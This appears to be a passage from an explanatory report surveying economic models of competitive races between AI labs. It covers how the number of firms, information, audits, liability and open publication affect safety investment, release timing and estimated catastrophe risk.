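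Such a letter describes only the department's own intentions. It would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can also bring competition cases. One weakness in the subscribers' case is that publicly agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to hold back products. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. Those releases don't rule out an agreement to hold back products, since a slowdown in training might not affect releases for months.

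The Accord's regular meetings carry some of the same risk. Felstead notes that recognised standards organisations get rule-of-reason treatment when they develop standards, so the six companies would face less legal risk discussing how to test for hacking ability than when to release their next models. A clause limiting the speed of development would have reduced the pressure to release models more, but without a law to back it, the subscribers could have used the written agreement in court.

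## 2016 to 2026: economic models of a race between labs

The subscribers who sued the labs claim that AI would have progressed faster under full competition. Nobody can observe that alternative, or how soon a lab would have released a model without its rival. In a formal model, an economist can remove the rival and calculate what changes. The models of the past decade disagree on important points because they start from different assumptions.

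### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

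A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n equally careful teams lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

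s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this gives a value above 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team wins less often, and so has less to lose from being careless. The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
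| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because it lets teams see when being less careful would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking less care. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it leads by 0.3 and e is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because any more caution could let the second team overtake it.

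Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of five is more likely to be strong and strong teams have no need to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that states have less reason to take risks when they learn they are far apart in capability, and more when they learn they are close.

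The 2013 model has a single race with one winner and one choice of safety level. AI labs choose a safety level again with every version, and a lab that falls behind can keep selling and catch up.

### More firms and earlier releases

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda said in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because other firms are racing.

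Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 40% chance of destroying three firms, each with a business worth $100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner of the race $50 billion. Even the winner then has an expected loss of $10 billion. But a firm that drops out while the others continue has an expected loss of $40 billion. If it stays and has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected loss is $30 billion. Each firm therefore prefers to stay, though all three would be better off if they stopped together.

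In this model, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms with more resources are safer because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting the supply of chips could therefore make an industry with few labs more dangerous.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied release dates more directly. In their model, two firms each have a finished product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it in a second period. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

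Even perfect testing doesn't always persuade the firms to wait. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period in the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5. An untested release then loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), so the two firms together would earn more by testing first. Suppose also that the correlation between the products' risks is 0.5, and that both periods count equally. The outcome then depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

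- If it keeps 75%, both firms release untested products, whatever each expects the other to do.
- If it keeps 60%, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- If it keeps 55%, both firms wait.

It is unclear which of these cases is closest to the AI market. Choi and colleagues expect early firms to have a strong advantage because their users' data improves the product, and because an assistant that knows its user's habits is hard to replace. But Google's tool for importing memories from other assistants makes switching easier, and Vercel's customers change models quickly, which suggests that early customers may not stay long.

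Competition can also make firms too slow in this model. If testing is unreliable and the two products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. The firms then release fewer products early than would maximize their joint profits.

### When labs can keep to a safe pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two selfish firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm is "pacing" if it develops no faster than safety research advances, and "racing" if it always develops at full speed.

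A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but a permanent race cannot.

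With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing even when the danger is much smaller. Pacing may still fail if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. Hassabis and Amodei described a similar problem in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes both remarks. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, the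 race can continue until disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

Secrecy about internal models makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a lab's progress only after six months, when it deploys the model. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a lab that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten it. An auditor under the White House Accord could shorten the delay only if its findings reached the other labs, which the Accord doesn't require.

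This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals can raise the risk. In their model, teams act only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so knowledge helps them deter cheating.

The models also differ on whether danger slows a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), greater danger widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy AGI even though doing so harms society. The difference probably arises because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can remove the danger by holding back together, whereas a competitor that expects its rival to deploy anyway gains little safety by waiting.

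### Gan's estimate of what racing costs

Gan tried to quantify the effect of competition by modeling a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. They use another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

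Two forces make these labs go faster than they would under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their combined payoff. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The second is a contest for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A lab wins 55% of the time if both rivals are a year behind it, compared with 33% if all three are level.

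Delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period). Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers this hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing lab demands a much larger reduction:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The requirement is 33 times as high as under a common rule, mostly because of the contest. Gan calculates these outcomes:

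| Case | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The contest's share of the 69-percentage-point difference between racing and the common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 points, or 91% of the difference. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average over both orders is 65%.

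The common rule requires an extreme cut in research because moderate cuts cause little delay. The arrival date T(x), in months, depends on the research share x:

exp(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (exp(γT₀) − 1)

The racing case gives x₀ = 0.5 and T₀ = 18. Setting ε to 1/2 means a lab needs four times the computing to double its research pace. With γ = ln 2/12, research capacity doubles every year at a constant share, because the labs keep adding chips.

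If the labs halve their research share to 25%, the factor (0.5/0.25)^½ is 1.41. Since exp(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83, the last bracket is 1.83, and the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59. The arrival date is then 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months, only about four months later than with a 50% share. Half the computing still gives 71% of the research pace, and the growing supply of chips offsets part of the loss. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. Stretching the period to 69 months would require cutting the share to 0.06%, less than an eight-hundredth of the racing share.

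### Assumptions behind the 18 and 69 months

Gan's figure of 18 months under racing is an assumption. He took it, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based both figures on judgement. He also assumed that racing labs use half of their computing for capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model therefore estimates how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, and how much a common rule would then slow them, but it doesn't test whether real labs would do so.

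The 69-month figure depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, and takeoff would last about 48 months by the arrival formula. The contest's average share of the difference falls to 44%, so the hazard externality matters more.

The model no longer fits if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%. The labs' impatience and the hazard externality alone then push research above 50%, so no contest that rewards speed can produce the assumed share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe. He argues that the chance in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable but leaves the model's most important input to judgement.

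The fit also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. All the danger then falls within a short period, so a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through that period faster. The value of delay no longer rises steadily with research speed, and a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better to go much faster or almost stop.

### Audits, restraint and open publication

In Gan's model, the White House Accord leaves each lab free to race, but its audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though labs would also raise their capability research to 75% of computing. Adding a common rule on speed at the same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1%. The model doesn't cover how well auditors detect problems, so it may miss some of the Accord's benefits.

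One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06% for the whole takeoff period, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. In other versions of the model, rivals speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is worth less than three times each lab's existing business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to more caution, since their model predicts that rivals will slow down too and that everyone may benefit. Neither model covers a short pause like OpenAI's, which did not commit the company to anything afterwards.

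Gan's most surprising result is that open publication slows the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead by racing. Each lab's research also advances all three, so each takes the full danger into account. But the model assumes that three labs sharing their findings progress no faster than each would alone. In practice, sharing would probably save them work and speed everyone up. Gan also notes that labs could publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

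### Can competition reward safety?

Customers and investors can punish carelessness, as investors did after Bard's telescope error. The model by Choi and colleagues includes a similar incentive. If both firms release early and only one product proves safe, its maker gets the whole market. In the example above, each firm has an 8% chance of winning the market this way. But firms in the model can choose only when to release, not how safe to make the product, so the model can't show whether this incentive would lead to more safety work.

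The prize for coming first may also be smaller than most of these models assume. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy advances, and AI products have few of the network effects that could keep a first mover dominant. In Gan's model, if the contest rewards a head start half as strongly, labs use 8% of their computing for capability research instead of 50%, and takeoff lasts 29 months. The chance of catastrophe falls to 49%, still eight times as high as under a common rule.

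Customers mostly reward safety they can see. A company that buys a coding agent soon notices if the agent's programs fail, but may never learn that the same model would help a stranger attack a power station. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition therefore protects better against unreliable products than against rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders.

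Making firms pay for such harm would strengthen the incentive. For a firm without rivals, Choi and colleagues calculate the ideal liability as D / (1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers, both measured as multiples of the firm's profit. If the harm is 10 and the benefit is 1, the firm should pay 5. Paying the full 10 would make the firm too cautious because it doesn't receive the consumers' benefit. With two firms, liability alone may not be enough, since each can still gain by releasing before the other.

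### Why research speed does not determine release dates

In Gan's model, the only date that matters for each lab is the end of its takeoff period. Real labs decide many times before then whether to turn their latest research into a product. Over 18 months, a lab that released a model every 20 days would launch 27, while one that released every six months would launch three, even if both did research at the same speed and finished on the same day.

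A lab can also release models while its research slows, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna during its second training pause. A lab in a hurry might keep its best model for its own researchers and release less. In Gan's model, labs gain nothing from a launch because their payoffs exclude customer revenue. The model also starts only once AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it doesn't apply to launches such as Bard or GPT-4o.

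The Toulouse model of Choi and colleagues does concern releases, but it has only two periods of unspecified length, so researchers can't use it to estimate whether a rival moves a launch by a day or by six months. It suggests that labs will hurry more in markets where early customers tend to stay, such as business software with long contracts, than in markets where developers can switch models quickly. Researchers could look for this pattern.
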